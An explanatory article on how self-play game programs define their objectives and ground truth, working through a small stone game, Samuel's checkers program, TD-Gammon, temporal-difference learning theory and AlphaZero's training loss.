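# Is the objective of a self-play game program fixed, and what is its ground truth?

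## What "objective" and "ground truth" mean when a program learns from its own games

Self-play trains a game program against copies or earlier versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the games where self-play has led to play beyond human expertise. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) notes that programmers have used the idea for more than half a century, mostly without a formal definition. The paper defines self-play in terms of a learner, a store of versions of that learner, and a rule for choosing which of them it plays next. In the oldest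 and simplest form, naive self-play, the store holds only the newest copy, so the opponent changes every time the learner does.

The rules of the game stay the same, but writers give different answers about whether the program's objective does. Quanta Magazine (2018) described a fixed objective for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the objective is to maximise that score. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a changing one. It says self-play is an algorithm that "poses and masters a sequence of objectives", with each version of the program serving as the next one's test. Both answers depend on what "objective" means, and writers on self-play use the word for at least four things.

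### Games, policies and outcomes

The simplest setting is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When the game ends, the rules assign each player an outcome of +1, 0 or −1, and the two outcomes add up to zero.

A policy is a rule that takes a position and returns a move, or a probability for each legal move. The rule can be a bad one. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives the examples of a player who numbers the legal moves and always plays the first, and one who picks a legal move at random. In current programs, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those parameters.

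A very small game is enough to make these terms concrete. Four stones lie on a table. The players take turns to remove one stone or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose both players choose at random, giving each legal move the same probability. The first player's chance of winning follows from the chances in smaller piles:

- With one stone left, the player to move takes it and wins every time.
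- With two left, taking both wins, while taking one leaves the last stone to the opponent. The player to move wins 50% of games.
- With three left, taking one hands over a pile of two, from which the opponent wins half the time. Taking two hands over the last stone and loses. The average of 50% and 0% is 25%.
- With four left, taking one hands over a pile of three, from which the opponent wins only 25% of games, so the player who moved wins 75%. Taking two hands over a pile of two and wins 50%. The average is 62.5%.

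On the scale from −1 to +1, winning 62.5% of games and losing 37.5% comes to an average outcome of +0.25.

### Four things called the objective

The rules define a payoff function J(v, w), which is policy v's average outcome over a great many games against policy w, with each moving first in half of them. Balduzzi and colleagues write such a function as φ(v, w), measured, for instance, as v's probability of winning minus one half, and they treat the game as just this function. Training does not change J, so the payoff of one given policy against another is the same at the start of a training run as at the end. But J depends on both policies, so a learner can maximise it only after someone has specified the opponent.

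Fixing the opponent w produces a second kind of objective. J(v, w) becomes a function of v alone, J_w(v), which a learner can try to raise. Balduzzi and colleagues borrow the programmers' word "curry" for this step, which gives a separate objective for each opponent. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), who train simulated robots to fence and box, show that a frozen opponent makes the problem an ordinary one because the opponent's replies become part of the environment. For example, playing against an opponent who takes one or two stones at random is no different from playing with a machine that removes one or two stones between turns by coin toss. Changing the opponent changes the environment, even though the rules stay the same.

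Telling a program to maximise its average result against itself gives it nothing to improve, because that average is zero for every policy, random or perfect. When a policy plays its own copy, one seat receives +1 and the other −1, or both receive 0. If J(v, w) is v's average result against w over both seats, then J(v, w) = −J(w, v), so J(v, v) = −J(v, v) and must be zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train language models on games of this kind in *GAMESMITH*, give this reason for defining their objective one seat at a time. The learner occupies one seat, a copy of its current policy occupies the other, and the training step treats the copy's moves as part of the environment. The full update adds the adjustments from the two seats.

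The stones show what freezing the copy achieves. Let q be the probability that a player takes both stones when two remain, and leave all its other choices random. Starting from four stones against an opponent whose probability is q′, this player wins with probability

(1 + q)/4 + (1 − q′)/2,

where the first term covers the games it opens by taking one stone and the second those it opens by taking two. Converting to the outcome scale and averaging over both seats gives

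J = 0.75 × (q − q′).

If q and q′ rise together, J stays at zero and provides no training signal. If q′ stays at 0.5, J rises with q until q = 1, which is correct play. Copying the improved player into the other seat then returns J to zero, although the learner plays better than before.

Changing the opponent does little harm here, because the opponent's skill only subtracts a constant and q = 1 is best against everybody. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive when its payoff is one player's rating minus the other's. The choice of opponent still affects how fast a program learns. In their analysis of games that follow the Elo formula, the S-shaped curve behind chess ratings, a learner far stronger than its fixed opponent already wins nearly every game, so small changes to its policy hardly affect the results and the learning signal vanishes. When strategies beat one another in a circle,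 as in rock-paper-scissors, the best policy depends on the opponent.

How often to replace the opponent is then an engineering choice, and practice varies. Rho and colleagues object that playing the current copy gives a "continuously moving training objective". At the start of each game, they draw an opponent from a pool of saved versions, choosing the most recent with a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, and keep it fixed until the game ends. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, compared the two methods and found that training against the current copy did better on all three tests, for example 64.8% against 61.6%. Its proposed explanation is that an opponent of the learner's own strength exposes the mistakes the learner is still making. The margins are small and the result concerns one game, but it is evidence against treating a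 moving opponent as a defect in itself.

A third use of "objective" refers to the loss, the measure of error that one training step reduces. AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind, had a value network, which took a position s and returned a value estimate v_θ(s), its prediction of the outcome (θ stands for the network's parameters). Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it to reduce the squared error

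(z − v_θ(s))²,

where z is the actual outcome of the game. The outcome z serves as the training target, the number towards which the update pushes the network's output. The positions and outcomes came from games that AlphaGo's strongest policy network played against itself, 30 million positions from as many separate games. A different policy would have supplied different data to the same formula.

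A program can train on its own estimates instead of game outcomes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) contrasts AlphaZero, which learns values from finished games, with a method that looks one move ahead and uses the network's best current estimate among the reachable positions as the target. Training a program on its own estimates of later positions is called bootstrapping. If a network's estimates for the stone game equalled the random-play averages, its target for four stones would be +0.5, because a pile of three is worth −0.5 to the opponent who receives it. That target would change if the estimate for three stones changed.

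The word "loss" can also mislead here. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a teaching page on policy-gradient methods (which make moves more probable when good outcomes follow them), cautions that the "loss" in such programs is not a loss in the usual sense. An ordinary loss averages over a fixed body of data, whereas this one averages over games the program played with its current parameters, so its values at different steps measure error on different data.

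Finally, people use "objective" to mean the solution, which is the policy or set of policies that training should reach. A best response to an opponent is a policy with the highest possible payoff against it. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In a game without chance or hidden information, perfect play by both sides is an equilibrium. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, defines perfect play by requiring that, after each move, the position be worth as much to the player who moved as it was before. By Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theorem, which he also mentions, either one player can force a win in such a game or both can force at least a draw, so the solution exists before any training begins.

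It is less settled whether perfect play is the solution to aim for. Hernandez and colleagues consider another, the policy with the highest average reward against all possible opponents. Nobody can compute that average outside toy cases, and Hernandez and colleagues regard the versions saved during self-play as a stand-in for it. The two solutions can differ. With three stones left, both moves lose against a perfect opponent, so either counts as perfect play. Against a random opponent, taking one stone wins half the time and taking two never wins.

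### Three candidates for ground truth

Ground truth is whatever a prediction is finally checked against. If a value network returns +0.25 for the four-stone position, whether that is correct depends on which quantity it is compared with. Silver and colleagues define three that could be used.

The outcome z of the game just played is the most tangible candidate for ground truth. A game engine computes it from the rules, so no one can dispute it. But z is +1 or −1, so an estimate of +0.25 differs from it in every game, by 0.75 after a win and by 1.25 after a loss. Under random play, a player may well lose from a winning position, and z doesn't show whose mistake caused the loss.

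Averaging over many such games gives the value under current play, which is the expected outcome from position s when both sides choose their moves by policy p. Silver and colleagues write this as v^p(s). If p is random play, the network's +0.25 is exactly right.

The exact value, v*(s), is the outcome when both sides play perfectly. One finds it by backward induction, which starts from the end of the game and assigns each position the value of its best move. With no stones left, the player to move has already lost, so the value is −1. One stone or two are worth +1, since the player to move can take everything. Three stones are worth −1, because either move hands the opponent a winning pile. Four stones are worth +1, because taking one leaves the opponent with three. The random-play calculation went through the same positions and averaged over the moves where backward induction takes the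 maximum:

v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(s′) among the positions s′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because s′ is the opponent's turn. Judged by v*, the network's +0.25 is too low by 0.75.

As the players improve, these quantities change unevenly. Suppose both learn to take two stones when two remain but still choose at random otherwise.

| Stones left | Value under random play | Value once both players take the last two | Exact value |
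|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.25 | 0 | +1 |

For four stones, the value under current play has fallen from +0.25 to 0, even though both players have become stronger. This moves it further from the exact value, which is +1 throughout. The value fell because opening with two stones is a mistake that a random opponent punished half the time and the improved opponent punishes every time. Once the players also learn to open with one stone, the first player wins every game from this position, so the outcome and the value under current play both equal the exact value. Before that, outcomes vary from game to game, and their average depends on who is playing.

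Training on outcomes moves a network's predictions towards the value under current play, because the mean outcome is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For four stones, as long as play stays random, a prediction of +0.25 has an average squared error of 0.9375, while the exact value, +1, has a higher error of 1.5. Even a network that has learned the value under current play perfectly still shows a large error on single games.

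Silver and colleagues wrote that they would ideally like to know the exact value, v*, but in practice they estimated the value for their strongest policy and hoped it was close to v*. Such a network's estimate can differ from v* for two reasons. The estimate may be wrong about the value under current play, an error that more games from the same policy can reduce. The value under current play may also differ from v*, and only better play can reduce that difference.

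The stone game doesn't require a network, because the pattern continues and the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of three. Shannon gave a similar rule for Nim, an older game played with several piles of matches, and noted that somebody had built a machine that played it perfectly. He also described backward induction for chess and estimated how long it would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side in a typical game, there are some 10^120 variations to examine, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Every chess position has an exact value, but nobody has a practical way to compute it for most positions.

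Boige and colleagues reserve the term "ground truth" for exact values, so they had to choose their games with this in mind. They had a perfect solver for Connect Four that evaluates any position in less than a second, and a specialised one for the connection game Hex on a seven-by-seven board. They added artificial games with values known by construction. They had no practical solver for Othello or for Go on a nine-by-nine board, so they measured their program in those games by its results against another program.

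## Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon: learning from one's own estimates

When nobody can compute the exact value of a position, a program can still train on an estimate somewhat better than its current one. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes an IBM program that did this. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and used the result to correct its score for an earlier position. Gerald Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes an IBM backgammon program that used a related method and played nearly as well as the best humans. Both programs produced most of their own training targets, so the targets changed as the programs learned.

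### A score that should agree with its own look-ahead

Samuel's program scored a position with a weighted sum of numerical features, which he called a polynomial. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. It also added the piece advantage, which compares the two sides' pieces and counts a king as one and a half men.

To choose a move, the program usually searched at least three moves ahead and scored the positions where the search stopped. It then computed a score for the current position, called the backed-up score, by backward induction from those scores, as in the stone game but with estimates in place of exact values.

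The program learned by comparing two such numbers. Suppose the polynomial gives a position a score of +4. The program moves, the opponent replies, and a search from the new position backs up a score of +10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, so the earlier score was probably too low. Features that raised it should get more weight, and features that lowered it should get less. When delta is negative, the corrections are reversed. The program made these changes indirectly, by tracking how often the sign of each feature's contribution matched the sign of delta and setting the weights from those correlations.

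Samuel saw that this was circular, because the only standard for improving the polynomial was the polynomial itself. He answered that its errors matter less the further ahead the program searches; a search that reached the end of every game would not need the polynomial.

Winning and losing had a smaller role. In self-play the program acted as two players: Alpha, which changed its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial. If Alpha did neither several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a possible dead end. Results therefore decided which polynomials the program kept, but the program never used a game's result as the training target for a position in that game.

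In Samuel's early experiments, the moving target made the weights oscillate, because the program compared a score computed with old weights against one computed with new weights. Samuel likened this to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He stopped the oscillation by rescoring the stored position after each correction, so that both scores used the same weights. Even then, in a first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Alpha won 16 of those games and lost 12.

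After further changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six, and its weights were much steadier. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second series. Amateurs who played the program midway through the first series found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of that series observers rated it a better-than-average player. Samuel did not think the program had played enough games to show that the procedure was stable or that it led to the best weights.

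Samuel also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions together with their backed-up scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. In endings such as two kings against one, almost every move preserves the win, so these moves all received winning scores, and the scores didn't favor moves that finished the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time it passed back one level, so that a closer win scored higher than a distant one.

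### Values that are consistent and useless

The program could adjust every weight except that of the piece advantage, a term Samuel regarded as part of the definition of the task. If the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. The programmer therefore had to fix the sign.

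He gave a second reason in a footnote. Without a fixed term, the program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then have the same score, so the polynomial would always match its look-ahead and delta would always be zero, even though the polynomial contained no information about the game.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their reinforcement learning textbook, argue that the fixed term made this failure less likely but did not rule it out. The adjustable weights could still cancel the piece advantage if some combination of other features rose and fell with it. They suggest this might explain why Samuel's program sometimes got worse with practice. Samuel thought that setting the largest weight to zero freed the program from a local peak, a set of weights that no small change improves. The reset may instead have freed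 the program from scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning. The published results do not show which explanation is correct. Samuel's program did test separately for the end of the game, and it gave extra weight to deltas large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss, so some information about endings may have reached the polynomial, though nothing in the procedure guaranteed this.

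A chain of two positions shows the problem in its barest form. Position A always leads to position B, and after B the game ends in a win for the player whose values are being estimated. A learner that only makes successive estimates agree has one condition to meet:

V(A) = V(B).

Any pair of equal estimates meets this condition, such as 0 and 0 or −0.7 and −0.7. Playing more games would not help the learner choose between them. Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own answers can fail in a similar way.

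A second condition, V(B) = +1, leaves only one solution. Suppose both estimates start at 0, and after each move the learner closes half the gap between an estimate and its target. The target for A is the current estimate for B, and the target for B is the outcome.

| Games played | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
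| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

In the first game A's estimate doesn't change, because its target is still 0. The outcome first affects A's estimate in the second game, through B's estimate. A's target is different in each of the four games, although the true value of both positions is always +1.

### TD-Gammon

Sutton (1988) turned this idea into a general method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the difference between it and the next one. He named Samuel's player as a forerunner and proved that the method converges in some special cases. Tesauro then tried it on a much harder problem, backgammon.

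In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board in opposite directions. A piece that lands on a single enemy piece sends it back to the start. The dice allow several hundred continuations at each turn, too many for a deep search, so TD-Gammon used a neural network to predict from a position how the game would end. The program played both sides, choosing the move that led to the position with the best prediction for the side making it. The network had separate outputs for ordinary wins and double-value wins (gammons), but the rule is easier to follow for a single output.

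Let Y_t be the prediction at step t and w the network's weights. After each move, the weights change by

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ_{k=1..t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k.

The first bracket is the difference between successive predictions, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives how much the prediction for position k would change if each weight were increased slightly. The sum applies the correction to the predictions for all positions so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older positions. When the game ends there is no next prediction, so the actual outcome z replaces it and the difference becomes z − Y_f, where Y_f is the last prediction.

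In the two-position chain, with α at 0.5 and both estimates at 0, only the final difference in the first game is nonzero. If λ is 0, only B's estimate changes, rising to 0.5, as in the table. If λ is 1, A's estimate also rises to 0.5, and if λ is 0.5, A's rises to 0.25.

At λ = 1 the method stops bootstrapping. The differences that affect position k add up to

(Y_{k+1} − Y_k) + (Y_{k+2} − Y_{k+1}) + … + (z − Y_f) = z − Y_k,

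because every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Apart from small changes to the weights during the game, each prediction then moves towards the outcome itself, which is how AlphaGo's value network and later AlphaZero learned. Lower values of λ give more influence to the network's own later predictions.

The network began with random weights, so its first games were aimless and often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. Tesauro found that it learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the number of pieces at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, his previous program.

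Neurogammon was trained on 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides, and his move was treated as the right answer in every position. Its ground truth was one strong player's judgement, which was enough to win the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Its comparison with TD-Gammon is uneven, since self-play supplied 500 times as many games, but much of the appeal of self-play is that it can supply games without an expert. It also avoids copying experts' mistakes. Tesauro pointed out that backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

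The versions of TD-Gammon that played leading humans added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, but their training targets still came from self-play.

| Version | Training games | Games against experts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 40 | −1 point |

The 40 games in the last row were against the former world champion Bill Robertie, who trailed until the final game, when he went ahead. Version 2.0 also searched deeper than before. Forty games with dice are weak evidence that the two were equally strong, but analysis of individual moves also supports that conclusion. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games and judged its positional sense far better than his own, though he saw small technical weaknesses.

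Much of that analysis used rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to an exposed point, which is called slotting. A different move scored better in TD-Gammon's rollouts, and Tesauro reports that slotting almost vanished from tournaments. By 1995 experts treated such rollouts as the most reliable check available. But these rollouts measure a position's value under TD-Gammon's play, which can differ from its exact value. Tesauro acknowledged this difference and thought it mattered little in practice. Slotting later returned for one of the rolls, a 2-1.

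Tesauro attributed much of the program's success to features of backgammon. The dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a learner might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy whose results are consistent within that set. He cited Samuel's checkers program as a case where self-play had gone wrong. Backgammon games also end even under random play, so every game produces an outcome. Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" produce decent play, which gives the network a good starting point.

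He expected chess and Go to be harder because a piece's value in those games depends more on the pieces around it. Returning to Samuel's look-ahead scores helped in chess. In *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009) trained a program named Meep by moving its estimate for every position in a search tree towards the score the search had backed up to that position. Meep started from small random weights, learned from self-play alone, and reached master level against people online.

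### An update that is not a gradient

How far the moving target matters depends on whether the policy also moves. Suppose first that it does not. The true values then satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward on the next step, s′ is the next position and E means the average over chance and the policy's choices. The discount rate γ reduces the value of later rewards, much as Samuel's shrinking scores did. In a game, r is usually zero until the end and γ is usually 1.

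For γ below 1, *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) restates the classical result that this equation has exactly one solution, the true values. If we apply the right-hand side to two different guesses, the largest difference between them becomes at most γ times as large, so repeating the step brings all guesses together. This argument fails when γ equals 1, but the result still holds if the game is certain to end, because every chain of positions then leads to an outcome that doesn't depend on the estimates.

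For a fixed policy, then, the correct answer does not depend on the learner. The textbook way to approach it would be to reduce the average squared distance between the estimates and the true values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the true values are unknown in practice, so TD methods put r + γV_w(s′) in their place. With λ at 0, the error and the update are

δ = r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s),

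w ← w + α δ ∇V_w(s).

The weights w appear in both the estimate and the target in δ. The update accounts for how changing w affects the estimate but ignores how it affects the target, so it is called a semi-gradient update.

Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009), in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, cite a 1993 paper by Barnard for the fact that TD is not true gradient descent. The two-position chain can be used to prove this. Let a and b be the estimates for A and B. The update changes a in proportion to b − a and changes b in proportion to z − b. If these two expressions were the partial derivatives of some function f with respect to a and b, then the derivative of b − a with respect to b would equal the derivative of z − b with respect to a. But the first is 1 and the second is 0, so no such f exists. Even in this small case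 with a fixed policy, TD does not descend any error surface, although it still reaches the right answer.

Differentiating the target too would restore a true gradient, but it can produce worse values. Sutton and colleagues give an example in which A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always ends with a reward of 1, and C always ends with 0. TD finds the correct values, which are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Minimising the squared difference between successive estimates gives 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C, because it pulls each estimate back towards the estimate for the previous position. These wrong values have an average squared error of 1/8 per game, against 1/4 for the correct values, so a learner that minimised this error would end up with them.

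A fixed measure does exist for linear estimates, which are weighted sums of features like Samuel's polynomial. Take the current estimates V_θ, where θ stands for the weights, and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to them, an operation written T. The result is usually not a weighted sum of the available features, so replace it with the closest one that is, an operation written Π. The projected Bellman error is the squared distance between where this began and where it ended:

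‖V_θ − ΠTV_θ‖²,

with each position counting in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD converges when the data come from the process being evaluated, and they bounded the remaining error. It converges to the point where the projected Bellman error is zero. Liu and Olshevsky, in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, later explained why a method that is not gradient descent behaves so much like it. They showed that the TD update is part of a splitting of the gradient of a suitably chosen function, so the convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost unchanged.

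The measure is fixed only while the policy is fixed, because the policy determines both the average inside T and how often each position occurs. In self-play, changing the weights changes the moves, which changes the measure.

### Changing policies, borrowed data and frozen targets

TD-Gammon did not meet these conditions, because its network was not linear and each update could change how both sides played. Tesauro wrote that a complete understanding of the learning process was still far away.

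Data from a different policy can cause outright divergence, even with linear estimates and a fixed policy to evaluate. Suppose position 1 leads to position 2, after which the game ends in a draw. The program has a single weight w and estimates the two values as w and 2w. The true values are both 0, so w should be 0. With γ at 1, an update at position 1 compares w with a target of 2w and changes w to

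w + α(2w − w) = (1 + α)w.

Raising the estimate raises the target twice as fast. If the data contain only this move and α is 0.1, a weight of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 updates. In games played to the end, the program also updates position 2, where the target is the outcome 0. That second update multiplies w by 1 − 4α. The two updates together multiply w by 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66 per game, so w shrinks to 0, as it should. The rules and the true values are the same in both cases, but only in the second do the data include the position at which the outcome corrects the estimates.

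A common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen copy of the learner, called the target network, and replace it with a fresh copy every K steps. Between replacements, training is ordinary regression towards fixed numbers. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) analyses this scheme for any K. If each step pulls the weights towards the solution for the frozen target more strongly than changes in the target shift the step, and the sampling noise is small enough, the weights converge to a small region around a single solution. K affects how much progress the learner makes between replacements, but not the solution or the accuracy it eventually reaches. For nonlinear networks, the paper assumes that the pull is stronger and does not prove it.

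The two-position example violates the condition when the data come only from position 1. If the frozen copy has weight w̄, the target is 2w̄, and enough training brings w close to 2w̄. Each new copy therefore has nearly twice the weight of the last. Shorter freezes lead to the same divergence in smaller steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Fellows and colleagues with showing that sufficiently long freezes can stabilise learning even with nonlinear networks and data from another policy. The example shows that long freezes are not enough without further conditions. If the data also include position 2, training against the frozen copy brings w to 0.4w̄, and successive copies approach 0.

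Another remedy is to give the learner a fixed objective, the projected Bellman error. Sutton and colleagues devised two algorithms that follow its gradient. One uses the ordinary TD update plus a correction for the part of the gradient that TD omits. Both converge even when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, provided that the estimates are linear and the evaluated policy stays fixed.

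Recent theory extends part of this account to neural networks. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) treat TD as regression on an objective that changes as the network learns. They study two-layer networks in the limit of very many units, with noise added to the updates and a penalty on large weights. The noise and penalty together pull the network towards the best fit for the current target, but each change in the network also changes the target. If the pull outweighs the target's sensitivity to these changes, the network converges exponentially fast to a single solution.

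That solution is not exactly the true value function, because the noise and the penalty distort it. When the network is able to represent the true values, Settai and colleagues bound the error by

√(τD / (1 − γ)),

where τ is the strength of the noise and D measures how far a set of weights that gives the true values lies from the weights that noise and penalty alone would produce. The bound becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, the usual setting for games. A further theorem covers a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move and derives its policy from those estimates, so the policy there changes during training. The environment still follows fixed probabilities, whereas in self-play it includes an opponent that is learning too.

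## AlphaZero: learning from finished games and from search

A program can keep its own estimates out of its value targets by waiting until each game ends and training on the result. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero both learned their values this way. Both programs ran a tree search before every move and also trained the network to predict which moves the search would favour. The search relied on the network's current estimates, so those estimates still shaped what the network learned next.

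In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random play, without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### One training cycle

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, written

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

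where s is the position and θ stands for the network's parameters. The output p gives a probability for each move, and v is the value estimate for the player to move.

To pick a move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation has three steps:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest sum Q + U, then do the same in the next position, until the path leaves the part of the game tree already explored. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves with few visits.
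2. Run the network on the new position to get p and v. If the game has ended there, take the value from the rules instead.
3. Add one to the visit count of every move on the path, and include the new value in each move's average Q.

The bonus for a move is

U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, the total covers all moves from the same position, and k is a constant. Early simulations therefore go mostly to moves that the network already favours, and later ones to moves with high averages. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, skips most continuations. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that it upset researchers brought up on the principle of trying every move, yet it worked much better in Go.

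The search target, π, is the share of visits that each move receives. AlphaGo Zero draws each of its first 30 moves at random in proportion to these shares, then plays the most visited move for the rest of the game. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any move has a chance of being tried.

When the game ends, the program scores it and stores a record (s, π, z) for every position, with z equal to +1 if the player to move in s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

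l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate, as in AlphaGo's value network.
- π·log p multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability by that move's share of the search visits and adds up the results. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when p equals π.
- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This penalty discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from merely memorising its data.

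After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating the training games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this test for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero always generates games with its latest parameters, running 800 simulations per move. Its loss is the same except that z can be 0, for a draw. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero lost no games.

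### One position, two sets of targets

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network returns v = 0.2 and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Of the 1,600 simulations, 1,120 go through the first move, 320 through the second and 160 through the third, so π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The player to move wins the game, so z = +1. With natural logarithms, the two parts of the loss are

(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64,

−(0.7 log 0.5 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 0.89.

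The loss before the penalty is 1.53. An update raises v and moves probability from the other two moves to the first. The loss cannot fall to zero on this example, because the second part is still 0.80 when p equals π.

Some days later the same position occurs again. The network has changed, and the search now finds a strong reply to the first move, so most visits go to the second move, giving π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). This time the player to move loses, so z = −1. Both targets have changed under the same rules of the game. If we keep the old outputs v and p to isolate the effect of the targets, the two parts of the loss become 1.44 and 1.14, for a total of 2.58. The update now lowers v and the probability of the first move.

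The store may hold both records at once. If training samples them equally often, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs v = 0 and p = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Neither search produced those probabilities, and no game of Go that AlphaGo Zero played ended with a result of 0.

Similar changes occurred in AlphaGo Zero's actual training. Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequences it played most often in self-play. After 10 hours it most often played a weak corner move, and after 47 hours a sequence that human professionals also play. Later it switched to a new variation of that sequence.

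| Part of the training | Does it depend on the current network? |
|---|---|
| Legal moves in a position | No |
| Score of a finished position | No |
| Formula for the loss | No |
| Positions that the games reach | Yes, since the network guides both players' moves |
| Average of z from a position | Yes, since it depends on how both sides continue |
| Search target π | Yes, since the search uses p and v |

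Silver and colleagues kept everything in the table fixed when they compared four network designs. They trained each design on the same fixed set of games from an AlphaGo Zero that had already trained for 72 hours, so the four losses were directly comparable, unlike losses from different days of an ordinary run.

The movement did not visibly harm training. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had suggested. Samuel's program, by contrast, needed a correction to stop its weights from swinging back and forth.

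### What the result of a game measures

The outcome z is the true result of a game between imperfect players. Averaged over many games, it measures a position's value under current play, which may be far from the exact value. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, although AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This is consistent with the distinction between the two values, since a position that is good for a professional can be bad for a program that continues differently.

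Some values of z do not come from a finished game. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned a training game when its search value fell below a threshold, so in those games its own estimate decided the result. The developers had it play 10% of games to the end anyway, and used those games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could have been won. They also cut off Go games after 722 moves and scored the board as it stood. In AlphaZero's training, chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws. These rules stayed fixed during training, but the developers chose them, and they differ slightly from tournament rules.

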